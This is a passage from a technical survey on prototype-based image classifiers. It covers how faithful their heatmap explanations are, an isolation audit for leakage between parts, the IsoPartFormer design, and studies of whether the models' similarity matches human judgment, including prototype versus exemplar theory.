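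Trained networks are rarely this extreme. Xu-Darme and colleagues found that, in ProtoPNet with a ResNet-50 backbone, deleting the right pixels, less than 2% of the image, typically removed more than 80% of a prototype's score. With a VGG-19 backbone, it took about 7% of the pixels. So a score may depend mostly on a small area even when the whole image can influence it, but the stretched map does not reliably show where that area is.

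Wolf and colleagues also compared ProtoPNet's explanations with formal requirements. The weighted sum is faithful to the scores that go into it, but the map is not faithful to the pixels, because it assigns credit to pixels that have no effect on the score and the credits do not add up to the score. Cropping the map to its top 5% also hides pixels that do affect the score.

### Earlier tests

An inaccurate heatmap can hide a fault in the model. In *This looks more like that*, Gautam, Höhne and colleagues (2021) trained ProtoPNet to classify traffic signs after putting a yellow square resembling a sticky note on every stop sign in the training images. The model recognised all the test stop signs with the square but only 6.5% of those without it. The heatmaps suggested that at most two of the ten stop-sign prototypes involved the square. Removing these two cut accuracy on the marked signs to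 21.6%, which seemed to confirm the heatmaps. But when the researchers refitted the final layer, accuracy on the marked signs rose to 88.8%, while accuracy on clean signs stayed at 38.2%. The other eight prototypes had evidently encoded the square as well.

Gautam and colleagues proposed a more precise map, prototypical relevance propagation. It traces a prototype's similarity score backwards through the network, dividing the score at each layer among the inputs according to how much they contributed. They tested it on a second model, trained on images in which half of the stop signs had the square. ProtoPNet's own heatmaps covered a wide area around the square, while the new maps showed that all ten prototypes responded to the square, some more strongly than others.

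The standard pictures can also suggest a fault that does not exist. Xu-Darme and colleagues found that these pictures placed 35.4% of the prototypes in a ProtoTree trained on birds almost entirely on the background. With relevance propagation, the figure was 0.5%, a single prototype. To test which method was more accurate, they deleted the pixels that each ranked highest, up to 2% of the image, and measured how much of the similarity score remained. On average, 98% remained after they deleted the pixels marked by the standard pictures, compared with 77% for relevance propagation, so the standard pictures had marked pixels that the model hardly used. A builder who removes "background" prototypes by eye could therefore discard good ones.

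For ProtoPNet on cropped bird photographs, the two figures were much closer, at 39% and 31%. When the bird fills most of the picture, even a badly placed box is likely to land on it.

A more direct test for leakage leaves the marked box alone and changes only the pixels outside it. *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (Sacha, Jura and colleagues, 2023) used an optimisation procedure to find small changes that would lower the score of the best-matching prototype. ProtoPNet's score fell by 23.7% on average, and its accuracy fell from 76.4% to 68.2%. This shows that outside pixels can influence the score. Because the procedure searches for the most damaging changes, the result is weaker evidence of how much those pixels matter in an ordinary photograph.

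Sacha and colleagues reduced the problem by changing the training. They covered random rectangles in half of the training images, and penalised the model if a prototype's score map changed when they hid everything outside the marked area. The same attack then lowered the score by only 1.7%, and accuracy fell from 76.5% to 74.0%. Covering rectangles without the penalty achieved much of the improvement, limiting the drop in score to 5.0%. It also raised accuracy on unaltered images to 78.6% and required almost no extra computation during training.

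Wolf and colleagues kept the trained model but replaced ProtoPNet's map with one that gives each pixel a Shapley value. This value is the average change in the prototype's distance when that pixel joins a set of other pixels, taken over all possible sets. Calculating it exactly is infeasible for a photograph, so they used an approximation. Deleting the pixels with the highest Shapley values changed the distance more than a thousand times as much as deleting the pixels ranked highest by ProtoPNet's map. Part of that difference may come from the pattern of deletion, because removing scattered pixels can disrupt a network more than removing a compact region of the same size.

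The better maps were also harder to read. They showed that the prototypes drew on most of the image, often including large areas of background. ProtoPNet's boxes had looked tidy because they left most of this out. Both repairs also complicate the argument for prototype networks, because relevance propagation and Shapley values are post-hoc methods, which these networks were supposed to make unnecessary.

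### The isolation audit

Leakage is a particular risk in vision transformers, where all patches exchange information. Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, a paper from November 2026, set out to measure how much prototype classifiers depend on it. Their isolation audit works on any transformer that credits its decision to regions of the image:

1. Run the trained classifier as usual and record the regions that its explanation marks.
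2. Encode each region alone, by removing all other patches from the input sequence. Apply the classifier's own decision rule to the results and measure accuracy.
3. Retrain the last blocks and the final layers under the same condition, and measure accuracy again.
4. Return to the original classifier and edit the pixels. Remove all regions except one, then remove only that one, and record the evidence for it each time.

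"Removing" a region in the last step means replacing its pixels with the mean colour, a blurred copy or noise. Write *e*ₙ for the evidence that the classifier credits to region *n* in the full image, *a*ₙ for the evidence when the other regions are gone, and *b*ₙ for the evidence when region *n* itself is gone. The two pixel measures are

cross-part conflation = Σₙ |*a*ₙ − *e*ₙ| / Σₙ |*e*ₙ|

retained evidence = Σₙ |*b*ₙ| / Σₙ |*e*ₙ|

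Suppose a classifier calls a skin lesion malignant and credits three regions:

| Region | Full image (*e*) | Other regions removed (*a*) | This region removed (*b*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Border | 4.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Centre | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Surrounding skin | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The evidence scores in the full image total 8. Removing the other regions changes the three scores by 1, 1 and 0.5, so conflation is 2.5/8, or 31%. Removing each score's own region leaves 3, 2.5 and 0.5, so retained evidence is 6/8, or 75%. Three quarters of the evidence reported as "border: 4.0" remains after the border is removed, although a doctor who sees that label would assume that the border is responsible for all of it.

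If all the evidence for a region comes from its own pixels, conflation is zero. Retained evidence can still be above zero, because the grey or blurred patch that replaces those pixels may count as weak evidence.

The formula for retained evidence has two weaknesses. It discards signs, so evidence that flips from +4 to −4 counts as fully retained. It also works only if a region without useful content scores about zero. Some scores, including ProtoPNet's similarity score, have a minimum above that, which the formula counts as retained evidence. An assessor can avoid both problems by using the signed difference in evidence between the two leading classes and recording the classifier's output for a blank image.

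### What existing models lost

Tomczyk and colleagues applied the audit to ProtoPNet on a small transformer backbone and to several later models. ProtoPFormer and ProtoViT adapt ProtoPNet to transformers. PDiscoFormer divides every image into the same set of learned parts. SOP encodes groups of patches separately, so it should lose little in the audit. The table shows results for the 200 bird species, with removed pixels replaced by the mean colour.

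| Model | Normal accuracy | Regions encoded alone | After retraining | Conflation | Retained evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 82.9% | 42.6% | 54.3% | 49.0% | 83.7% |
| ProtoPFormer | 84.0% | 35.7% | 43.1% | 33.9% | 83.7% |
| ProtoViT | 82.5% | 0.7% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 82.5% |
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8% | 55.9% | 85.1% | 42.8% | 66.0% |
| Zhu and colleagues' model | 89.2% | 56.6% | 80.3% | 20.7% | 85.6% |
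| SOP | 80.5% | 75.5% | 87.9% | 1.7% | 11.6% |

Every model except SOP lost at least 32 percentage points of accuracy when it had to classify each region in isolation. These five models retained between 62% and 108% of a part's evidence when its pixels were removed by any of the three methods. The 108% came from PDiscoFormer, whose evidence for its parts grew slightly when the parts were blurred.

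ProtoViT's low conflation may not be a good sign, because the measure, as defined, removes only the other marked regions. ProtoViT's marked regions together cover just 16% of the image, so the remaining 84% may have stayed visible and supplied the evidence.

SOP's good results are also less useful than they look. Its 20 groups of patches overlap almost completely, so removing the other groups takes away hardly anything outside the group being tested. Attributing the prediction to 20 nearly identical regions does not help anyone see which part of the bird mattered.

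### IsoPartFormer: a model without leakage between parts

The same paper introduces IsoPartFormer, which prevents leakage by keeping the parts separate throughout. It classifies an image in five steps:

1. A frozen backbone separates the object from the background, and the program crops the image to the object.
2. The program assigns each patch of the object to one of six parts. It learned the parts without labels and uses the same six for all images and classes.
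3. Each part passes through the transformer alone, with its position shifted to the centre of the grid.
4. Each of the 15 pairs of parts passes through the last four blocks together, so that the model can also use combinations.
5. The model compares every part and every pair with a learned prototype for each class, and adds up the results.

A part's contribution to a class score is *sw*(cos − 1), where cos is the cosine similarity between the part and the prototype, *w* is the share of the object that the part covers, and *s* is a learned scale. If *s* is 20, the head covers a quarter of the bird and the similarity is 0.8, the head contributes 20 × 0.25 × (0.8 − 1) = −1. A perfect match contributes 0 and everything else is negative. Because these raw numbers are awkward to read, the display compares the winning class with the next three. If the head contributes −3 to those three classes on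 average, the display shows +2 for the head. Across all parts, these differences add up exactly to the winner's lead over the average score of the three classes.

Each prototype is a learned vector, and the display illustrates it with the closest parts of training images. For birds, 99.2% of the parts among a prototype's five closest came from that prototype's own class.

Conflation is zero by design because no part can affect another part's calculation. Retained evidence was 5.9% when pixels were replaced with the mean colour and 18.8% when they were replaced with a blurred version, and all of it came from the replacement pixels.

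A more demanding test is whether the explanation predicts how much removing a part changes the score. Tomczyk and colleagues ranked the parts of each image twice, by claimed contribution and by the measured change in score. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.94 for IsoPartFormer, compared with 0.34 for PDiscoFormer, the next best model, and 0.17 for ProtoPNet.

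The most convincing comparison is with a version of IsoPartFormer that has the same parts, prototypes and training losses but lets all patches exchange information. Removing parts by blanking out their pixels gave a correlation of 0.90 for the isolated version and 0.31 for the other. Isolation must account for the difference, since nothing else changed.

They also replaced one part of a bird with the same part from another species. In the isolated version, the evidence from the new part favoured the species that part came from in 65% of cases and the original species in 3%. When patches could exchange information, the evidence favoured the original species in 86% of cases, because the rest of the bird still influenced it. Someone can predict the effect of such a change from the explanation only in the isolated version.

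Isolation costs between 0.7 and 3.2 points of accuracy on birds, aircraft and cars:

| Backbone and dataset | With information exchange | Isolated |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-g, birds | 92.6% | 91.9% |
| ViT-g, aircraft | 94.6% | 91.5% |
| ViT-g, cars | 95.0% | 93.3% |
| ViT-B, birds | 92.2% | 90.7% |
| ViT-B, aircraft | 93.5% | 90.3% |
| ViT-B, cars | 94.7% | 92.8% |

An ordinary classifier with the ViT-g backbone, which has 1.1 billion parameters, reached 92.1%, 93.3% and 95.1% on the three datasets, at most 1.8 points more than the isolated model. The larger drawback is computing time. IsoPartFormer needs 3.5 times as many operations per image as the ordinary classifier when both use ViT-g. The ratio rises to 33 with the much smaller ViT-B, because finding the object and its parts still requires the large backbones.

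Tomczyk and colleagues also acknowledge a gap in the guarantee. It applies only after the program has chosen the parts, and the program looks at the whole image to choose them. When they replaced a bird's background with one from another photograph and kept the parts fixed, no prediction changed. When they let the program find the object and its parts again, 21.5% of the predictions changed. Blanking out a part and then rerunning the whole system similarly lowered the correlation between claimed and actual effects from 0.93 to 0.62. In the version with information exchange, the correlation fell from 0.37 to 0.06, so isolation still helps, but 0.62 is the relevant figure for a deployed system.

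All 11 test datasets contain everyday objects and animals. The program can find a bird's head, wings and tail in every photograph, but a tumour has no such standard parts, and the object that stands out in a mammogram is the breast, not the lesion. Someone building a medical version would have to solve these problems first.

### How much the audit proves

Encoding a region alone gives a trained model an input unlike its training images, so its accuracy could collapse even if its explanations described its computation correctly. Tomczyk and colleagues ran several controls for this. Encoding the whole image as a single region reproduced the normal accuracy of ProtoPNet, ProtoViT and Zhu and colleagues' model, so the procedure itself does not reduce accuracy. Blocking attention between regions gave the same results as removing patches.

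Another control is more ambiguous. When the researchers divided the image into five compact chunks unrelated to the model's explanation, the accuracy of Zhu and colleagues' model fell to 64.3%, not far above the 56.5% for its own five regions. They conclude that no choice of regions avoids the loss. But the result also suggests that much of the loss occurs because the model performs poorly on fragments of any kind. The researchers warn against treating the size of the loss as the share of the decision that leaks.

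Retraining is meant to show whether accuracy fell because the input was unfamiliar or because it lacked information. PDiscoFormer recovered almost completely on birds, from 55.9% to 85.1%, so its regions contain most of the information it needs. But retraining also changes the model in other ways. On aircraft, PDiscoFormer reached 84.7% after retraining, compared with 50.6% in its normal state, because retraining adjusted blocks that its usual training leaves frozen. Accuracy after retraining therefore describes what a design could achieve rather than a model already deployed.

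The result also depends heavily on the choice of regions. ProtoViT's regions are so small that hardly any model could identify a bird from one of them. With IsoPartFormer's larger parts, ProtoViT classified 8.1% of the birds correctly without retraining and 44.8% with retraining, compared with 0.7% and 15.4% with its own regions. Even after retraining on the larger parts, its accuracy was 38 points below normal, so ProtoViT does depend on information outside the regions, but the 0.7% figure exaggerates how much.

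In a test of Zhu and colleagues' model with the larger ViT-g backbone, the model classified 9.3% of 300 photographs correctly from the patches it had labelled as bird, and 90.0% from those it had labelled as background. Tomczyk and colleagues conclude that the model relies on the background. But scenery alone could hardly identify the right species out of 200 in 90% of photographs, so it seems more likely that many "background" patches contained the bird. The explanation would be wrong in either case, but in the second, the poor division of the image into bird and background would be as much a cause as attention.

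The pixel measures avoid some of these problems, but their results depend on how the pixels are removed. PDiscoFormer's conflation was 43% when the pixels were replaced with the mean colour and 21% when they were blurred. For Zhu and colleagues' model, the figures were 21% and 8%.

The audit comes from researchers with a competing model, IsoPartFormer, which passes the conflation test by construction. They obtained the correlation of 0.94 by removing a part in exactly the way that suits IsoPartFormer's design, though blanking out pixels gave a correlation nearly as high, at 0.90. They otherwise treated the rival models fairly. They retrained them with the better of two training recipes and repeated the comparison for three of them with the same large backbone. With that backbone, SOP equalled IsoPartFormer's 91.9% on birds.

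Earlier studies also support the existence of leakage. Three other research groups had found misleading pictures in convolutional prototype networks by different methods, and Sacha and colleagues had changed scores by altering only pixels outside the box. The exact amount of leakage is much less certain, and it varies with the model, the regions and the method of removal.

### A procedure for an assessor

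An assessor should run these tests on images from the intended setting, because results on birds may not carry over.

1. **Check the sum.** For a few hundred test cases, add up the displayed contributions and compare the total with the model's output. Any difference should be no larger than rounding error. Confirm as well that the prototypes feed into the output at all.
2. **Save the regions.** Record how many the explanation marks, how much of the image they cover and how far they overlap. Very small regions make isolation look worse than it is, and overlapping ones can make conflation look better.
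3. **Remove each region.** Measure how much of its evidence survives, using at least two kinds of replacement. In an X-ray, one of them could be the same area from a healthy person's scan, which looks more natural than a grey square.
4. **Remove everything else.** Include the pixels that belong to no region, and measure how much the evidence changes.
5. **Compare claims with effects.** Rank the regions by their claimed contributions and by the effect of removing them, and calculate the rank correlation. Do this once with the regions fixed and once with the whole system running again on the edited image. Random regions of the same size provide a baseline.
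6. **Swap a region.** Replace it with the corresponding region from a case of another class. Its evidence should follow the new content, and the evidence for other regions should stay the same.
7. **Plant a marker.** Train a copy of the model with an obvious mark on all images of one class, as Gautam and colleagues did, and check whether the explanation reveals it. If only some prototypes seem to respond to the mark, remove them and refit the final layer to see whether the others respond too.
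8. **Scramble the prototypes.** Replace them with random values and compare the explanations before and after. If they hardly change, they cannot describe what the model learned. In IsoPartFormer, the rank correlation between the two sets of explanations was zero.
9. **Encode regions alone.** This requires access to the inside of a transformer. First make sure that encoding the whole image as one region gives the normal accuracy. Retrain only to compare designs, not to judge a finished model.

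If most of the evidence attributed to a region remains after the region is removed, the builder should not present the box as the source of the score. A simple first remedy is to train with random rectangles of the images covered, after which the assessor should repeat the tests. A map from relevance propagation may be more accurate than a stretched one, but the builder should label it as a post-hoc estimate. The builder can also drop the boxes and show the complete training image beside the new one. This tells the user less, but the builder avoids making a false claim about location.

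## Checking that the model's similarity matches human judgment

A person may see no likeness between a marked region and the prototype, even when that region did produce the similarity score. ProtoPNet's training loss rewards small distances between an image and the prototypes of its class, but it doesn't measure whether people see them as similar.

Psychologists have modelled human similarity since the 1960s, with formulas that closely resemble nearest-prototype and nearest-neighbour classifiers. This resemblance does not show that such classifiers reason as people do. A model can predict which category people will choose even when its similarity scores do not match their judgments of which pictures look alike, and an explanation by examples depends on that match.

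### Prototype theory and exemplar theory

Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2020), in *Capturing human categorization of natural images by combining deep networks*, credit Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues with showing in the 1970s that natural categories have no defining features, contrary to an older view that people learn a definition for each category. Each member shares features with some of the others, which is called a family resemblance. Some members are also more typical than others, so most people would call a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin.

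Prototype theory explains this by assuming that people store a summary of each category. *Analyzing the Benefits of Prototypes for Semi-Supervised Category Learning* (2024) describes the summary as having the same structure as a category member, with features that are frequent, average or otherwise representative. In 1968, Posner and Keele taught people to sort dot patterns, each a distortion of a prototype that the learners never saw during training. Afterwards, the learners classified the prototypes more easily than other new patterns from the same categories, as if they had averaged the patterns they had seen. Posner and Keele left open whether the averaging happened during learning or only when the prototype appeared.

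Medin and Schaffer (1978) proposed in *Context Theory of Classification Learning* that people need no summary of a category to classify something new. A new item acts as a cue that retrieves similar cases from memory, and the judgment depends only on those cases. A prototype that people have never seen is easy to classify because it resembles many stored cases.

In their theory, each mismatched feature multiplies the similarity by a number below 1, so one close match counts for more than several mediocre ones. If the number is 0.2, an item that differs by one feature from one stored case and by three from another has a total similarity of 0.2 + 0.008 = 0.208. An item that differs by two features from each case has a total of 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08, although the average number of mismatches is the same.

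Robert Nosofsky extended the theory in the 1980s to features that vary continuously, such as size. In his generalized context model, the distance between a new item **y** and a stored case **x** is

d(**y**, **x**) = (Σₖ wₖ|yₖ − xₖ|ʳ)^(1/r)

The attention weights wₖ add up to 1 and work much like the feature weights in LVQ. With r = 2, this is a weighted straight-line distance. The similarity to a category is a sum over all its stored cases, and the probability of choosing category A over category B follows from the two sums:

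S(A) = Σ exp(−β d(**y**, **x**)^q), summed over all **x** in A

P(A) = S(A)^γ / (S(A)^γ + S(B)^γ)

The sensitivity β sets how steeply similarity falls with distance, and q, usually 1 or 2, sets the shape of the curve. The response scaling γ sets how consistently people choose the category with the higher summed similarity. If r and q are both 1, similarity is the exponential of a sum over features, which equals a product with one factor per feature, as in Medin and Schaffer's rule.

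A prototype model can use the same formulas but replaces the sum with the similarity to a single point, the category's average. Typicality ratings do not show which of the two theories is correct. *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality* uses summed similarity to explain these ratings as well. On this account, a robin is typical because it resembles many stored birds.

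### A case on which the theories disagree

Suppose category A has members at 0 and 10 on a single feature, category B has members at 4 and 7, and a new item is at 9.5. All parameters are 1, so similarity is exp(−distance).

| Model | Similarity to A | Similarity to B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemplar | e^(−9.5) + e^(−0.5) = 0.607 | e^(−5.5) + e^(−2.5) = 0.086 | 0.88 |
| Prototype, with averages 5 and 5.5 | e^(−4.5) = 0.011 | e^(−4) = 0.018 | 0.38 |

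The exemplar model predicts A because one member of A is only 0.5 away. The prototype model predicts B because A's average is far from both of A's members.

Whether the two models disagree depends on the sensitivity, β. If β falls from 1 to 0.1, every stored case contributes almost equally, and the exemplar model gives A a probability of 0.497, which makes B very slightly more likely, as in the prototype model. Prototype-like choices in an experiment therefore do not prove that people store prototypes.

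### Smith and Minda's challenge

Laboratory studies mostly favoured exemplar models until Smith and Minda argued in 1998 that in some situations, particularly early in learning, people behave more as prototype theory predicts. *A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory* (2026) describes the design of Smith and Minda's second experiment. Each item had six features, each with two possible values. Category A contained the prototype 000000, five items that differed from it in one feature, and one exception, 111101, which looked like a member of category B. Category B was built the same way around 111111. People misclassified the exceptions at first and learned them later.

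An exemplar model can explain the later success because the exception eventually matches its own stored copy, but a prototype model can't, since the exception always remains closer to the wrong prototype. The dispute is about the early phase. The next table applies the formulas to this design, where *s* is the factor by which each mismatch multiplies the similarity.

| Model | Prototype 000000 classified as A | Exception 111101 classified as A |
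|---|---|---|
| Prototype, *s* = 0.5 | 98% | 6% |
| Exemplar, *s* = 0.5, γ = 1 | 84% | 42% |
| Exemplar, *s* = 0.5, γ = 2 | 97% | 34% |
| Exemplar, *s* = 0.2, γ = 2 | 99% | 86% |

Nosofsky and Zaki replied in 2002 that the evidence for prototypes had confounded what people store with how consistently they respond. With γ fixed at 1 and *s* at 0.5, the exemplar model gives typical items too low a probability of being classified correctly. Raising γ increases that probability but also makes the model wrong more often about exceptions, as learners are at first. If similarity then falls more steeply with distance as practice continues, the same model classifies the exceptions correctly. A prototype model needs no separate γ, because raising exp(−βd) to the power γ has the same effect as multiplying β by γ. Nosofsky and Zaki also reported that the exemplar model predicted choices better when the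 tests included new items.

Minda and Smith answered that the extra parameter makes the exemplar model so flexible that a good fit is weaker evidence for it. They had also pointed out that much of the evidence for exemplars came from studies that reused a single category structure with very few items.

Other theories take a middle position. *Automatic Adaptation to Concept Complexity and Subjective Natural Concepts* (2025) describes SUSTAIN, a model that represents each category by a few clusters and adds more as learning requires. A network with several prototypes per class is closer to SUSTAIN than to either of the original theories.

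### Half a million judgments of photographs

Most of these experiments used simple artificial items, such as circles or rows of features. Battleday and colleagues tested the theories on 10,000 small photographs from ten categories, including birds, cats, ships and trucks. They collected 511,400 category choices from 2,570 people, about 50 per photograph. People agreed on most photographs but disagreed on some, most often confusing cats with dogs, deer with horses, and cars with trucks. The models had to predict the distribution of choices for each photograph, not just the most popular category.

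To calculate distances, the models needed each photograph as a list of numbers. Battleday and colleagues compared five such representations:

- the raw pixels
- a hand-designed summary of the directions of edges
- the embedding from BiGAN, a network that learns to generate images without using labels
- the embedding from AlexNet, an early image classifier, which classified 82% of the photographs correctly
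- the embedding from DenseNet, a later classifier, which reached 93%

The representation mattered far more than the choice between prototypes and exemplars. Predictions were good with the two classifiers' embeddings and poor with the other three representations. Prototype models that could weight the features did about as well as exemplar models with every representation. The best prototype model predicted people's second most common answer 2 percentage points more often than the exemplar model and 3 points more often than DenseNet's own output. The advantage over DenseNet came mainly from ambiguous images.

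This result is sometimes cited as showing that prototype models outperform exemplar models, partly because the conclusion changed between versions. *Modeling Human Categorization of Natural Images Using Deep Feature Representations* (2017), an earlier study by the same researchers that covered only birds and planes, found that an exemplar model did best, with several prototype models close behind. The abstract of a 2019 preprint, *Capturing human categorization of natural images at scale by combining deep networks*, stated that prototype models did better. The published 2020 article claims only that the two can perform comparably, which is the safer reading. The comparison also slightly favoured prototypes, because one prototype model had separate feature weights for each category, and an exemplar model with separate weights would have taken too much computing.

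In the 2019 preprint, the plain prototype model, which compares an image with each category's average by ordinary Euclidean distance, predicted people's choices less well than the classifiers' own outputs did. Both kinds of model that succeeded used people's choices to adjust the distances. So the network's unadjusted distance was not a good model of human similarity, even for predicting choices.

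### Why the verdict depends on the representation

In the example with members at 0, 10, 4 and 7, the prototype model fails because no single cut-off separates the categories. Suppose the items also have a second feature, which is 1 for both members of A and 0 for both members of B. If the new item has the value 1 and people attend only to this feature, the item is at distance 0 from everything in A and 1 from everything in B. The exemplar and prototype models now both give A a probability of 0.73, even though only the description of the items has changed and nothing about human memory has.

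Battleday and colleagues found the same effect in simulations. Exemplar models outperformed prototype models as the number of training cases grew, when there were few features and the categories were complicated. With many features, there were more ways to separate the categories by a simple boundary, and both kinds of model performed equally well given enough cases. Laboratory experiments mostly used a few features, while the representations that work for photographs have roughly 64 to 1,024.

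Training also shapes the classifiers' embeddings so that a simple boundary separates the classes, which gives prototypes an advantage. Battleday and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that prototypes also did about as well as exemplars on pixels and edge summaries, which involve no such training. This only partly answers the concern, because neither kind of model predicted people's judgments well with those representations.

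Exemplar models still work well for some natural categories. *Automatic Adaptation to Concept Complexity and Subjective Natural Concepts* cites experiments in which these models accounted for how people learn to classify rocks. Battleday and colleagues note that rocks are easier to describe with a few features than a varied set of photographs is.

Later work casts doubt on how much a good fit proves. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) fitted 20 vision models to 4.5 million human similarity judgments, allowing each model's features to be reweighted and combined. It then generated artificial judgments from each fitted model and tested whether comparing the models' fits would identify the source. The comparison was correct less than 80% of the time, even with millions of judgments. When features can be adjusted this freely, a model with the wrong similarity can fit better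 than the one that produced the data.

The dispute between prototypes and exemplars gives builders some guidance on what to display, but has little bearing on which design to use. In *What Makes a Good Example?* (2026), people chose a few examples to represent a category. Models based on how well the whole set represented the category, with or without extra variety, predicted these choices better than models based only on typicality or only on variety. The difference was clearest when people chose two or three examples. This suggests that several well-chosen cases may convey a category more naturally than repeated typical ones.

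### Matches that people cannot see

A classifier could give every photograph of a dog the same embedding and still label them all correctly. The nearest neighbour it returns for a poodle could then be any dog, such as a greyhound. Real networks do not go this far, but training for classification favours embeddings that leave out differences within a class, even those that are obvious to people.

Hoffmann and colleagues argue that a display of matching patches is interpretable only if patches that the network scores as similar also look similar to a person, and vice versa. They found violations in both directions in ProtoPNet.

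To test the first condition, they took correctly classified bird photographs and chose a prototype that matched a sensible place, such as a bird's head. They then used an optimisation procedure to search for a small change to the pixels that would lower the prototype's score there and raise it somewhere else, such as the stomach. No colour value could change by more than 8 steps out of 255, which is too little for a person to notice. The head prototype then matched the stomach, sometimes with a higher score than it had given the head, and the network still classified the birds shown in the examples correctly.

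Hoffmann and colleagues tried to move each of the five best-matching prototypes in 200 photographs. At least one of the five moved in 99.5% of the photographs with a ResNet-18 backbone and in 93.0% with a ResNet-34.

Such noise does not arise by chance, so the experiment shows what can happen to the similarity score, not what happens in ordinary use. The test of the second condition is closer to practice. Hoffmann and colleagues saved the training images of 100 of the 200 bird species as heavily compressed JPEG files, as might happen if a dataset came from several sources. Compression leaves faint traces that people hardly notice. When they showed the trained network an uncompressed version of a test photograph, the score of its best-matching prototype fell sharply, and other prototypes often became the best matches.

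With a ResNet-18, accuracy also fell, from 80.2% when the test images had the same pattern of compression as the training images to 44.8% when none of them was compressed. The network had learned to use compression as a clue to the species, but the display still showed one bird's head next to another. A hospital's model could likewise learn to rely on a scanner setting used mainly for very ill patients.

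A simple change to the training data reduces this particular fault. Hoffmann and colleagues retrained the network after compressing each image with a probability of one half, so that compression no longer indicated the species. Accuracy with the ResNet-18 was then 74.7% on the test set with compressed species and 76.3% on the uncompressed one. The scores also changed much less between versions of an image, though the problem did not disappear completely.

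### Asking people whether a match looks right

Davoodi and colleagues asked crowd workers about matches on ordinary images of birds, cars, and cats and dogs. They tested ProtoPNet and five later models, including TesNet, which forces the prototypes of a class to point in different directions in the embedding. Each question showed workers two prototypes or two matches, and they could accept one, both or neither. For the last column of the table, workers saw the ten best-matching prototypes with their classes and relative scores, and guessed the model's answer.

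| Model | Prototype makes sense | Match looks similar | Model's answer guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% | 85.4% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% | 89.9% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | not tested |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |

People rejected most of the matches for every model, although the matches involved the prototypes that mattered most to the decision. Clear prototypes were not enough, since nearly all of TesNet's prototypes made sense on their own but people judged fewer than half of its matches to be similar.

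The high figures in the last column are consistent with this, because each prototype came with a class number and a score, so workers could guess the answer by adding up the scores without looking at the pictures. The test also included only images whose ten best matches were enough to reproduce the model's answer. ProtoPool did badly because each of its prototypes belongs to several classes.

Davoodi and colleagues attribute the poor matches to the classification task, which only requires an image to be closer to the right prototype than to the wrong ones. In an extreme case, TesNet used seven prototypes for seven classes of cats, dogs and related animals and classified about 88% of the images correctly, although the matches looked very unlike the prototypes.

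The results do not include how often workers would accept two patches that a person had chosen as a good match, so the percentages lack a baseline. If workers accepted 70% of those pairs, TesNet's 43% would look less bad. The workers were also not bird experts, and an expert might notice a shared wing bar that they missed.

Pardyl and colleagues asked 120 people an easier question about DisParQ. Participants saw several patches that illustrated one prototype, then chose which of four marked regions in a new image matched it, or "none of the above". The correct answer was the region that the model had matched to the prototype. The study compared DisParQ with PIP-Net and CFM, which learns its visual concepts on a backbone trained with text.

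| Model | All images | Birds | Cars | Mixed objects and animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DisParQ | 69.1% | 65.0% | 72.9% | 69.3% |
| PIP-Net | 60.1% | 63.6% | 63.6% | 53.2% |
| CFM | 51.5% | 50.0% | 56.7% | 48.6% |

Participants agreed with all three models much more often than the 25% at most that random guessing would give. They agreed most often with DisParQ, although its lead over PIP-Net on birds was too small to rule out chance. They also rated DisParQ's prototypes as the most consistent overall, but on the mixed images they gave all three models' prototypes similarly low ratings.

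The 69% figure and the 43% from Davoodi and colleagues measure different things. Someone choosing among a wheel, a door, a headlight and a window can pick the wheel without finding it especially similar to the wheels in the examples. The study also tested only the prototypes, not the unnamed attributes that DisParQ relies on to tell one kind of wheel from another. Nobody has yet shown that people can see the similarities these attributes encode.

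A builder who runs such a study should recruit the intended users and show them three kinds of pairs, mixed together and unlabeled: matches from the model, matches chosen by an expert, and random patches from images of the same class. The expert's pairs show the highest score the model could reasonably reach, and the random pairs show how often participants accept a match made by chance. With 200 independent judgments, an acceptance rate of 43% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. The builder should also save some images in another format or scan some patients on a second machine, and check whether the best matches stay the same.

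### Training the distance on human judgments

Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support*, trained a network to classify images and to agree with people about similarity at the same time. They showed crowd workers a reference image *r* and two others, and asked which of the two looked more like the reference. Each answer gives a triplet, with *p* for the chosen image and *n* for the other. With *d* for the Euclidean distance between two embeddings, the loss is

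λ Σ −log(probability of the right class) + (1 − λ) Σ max(d(*r*, *p*) − d(*r*, *n*) + 1, 0)

The first sum runs over the labelled images and the second over the triplets. If the chosen image is at distance 3 and the other at 2.5, the triplet adds 1.5 to the second sum. A triplet adds nothing if its chosen image is closer than the other by at least 1. Liu and colleagues set λ to 0.5, which gives both goals the same weight.

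Liu and colleagues deliberately used the same embedding to classify a case and to find similar cases to show. They argue that showing similar-looking cases from a separate network would be persuasion rather than justification, because those cases would be only a post-hoc explanation.

For photographs of butterflies and moths, the researchers collected 4,000 triplets from 80 people. For chest X-rays with and without pneumonia, they collected 2,000 from 100 people without medical training. They then asked new participants whether an image looked more like the nearest training image chosen by the new network or the one chosen by an ordinary classifier. Participants preferred the new network's choice 53.2% of the time for butterflies and moths, only just more than chance would explain, and 51.6% of the time for X-rays, which could easily be chance.

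Despite this small difference, the new network's examples helped people much more when they classified the X-rays themselves. They got 79.1% right with its examples, compared with 63.8% with the ordinary network's and 65.9% with random ones. This may be because people saw the nearest case from each class in this task, while the comparison of preferences used only cases from the predicted class. Training an ordinary classifier does little to make it learn which pneumonia X-ray looks most like a given healthy one.

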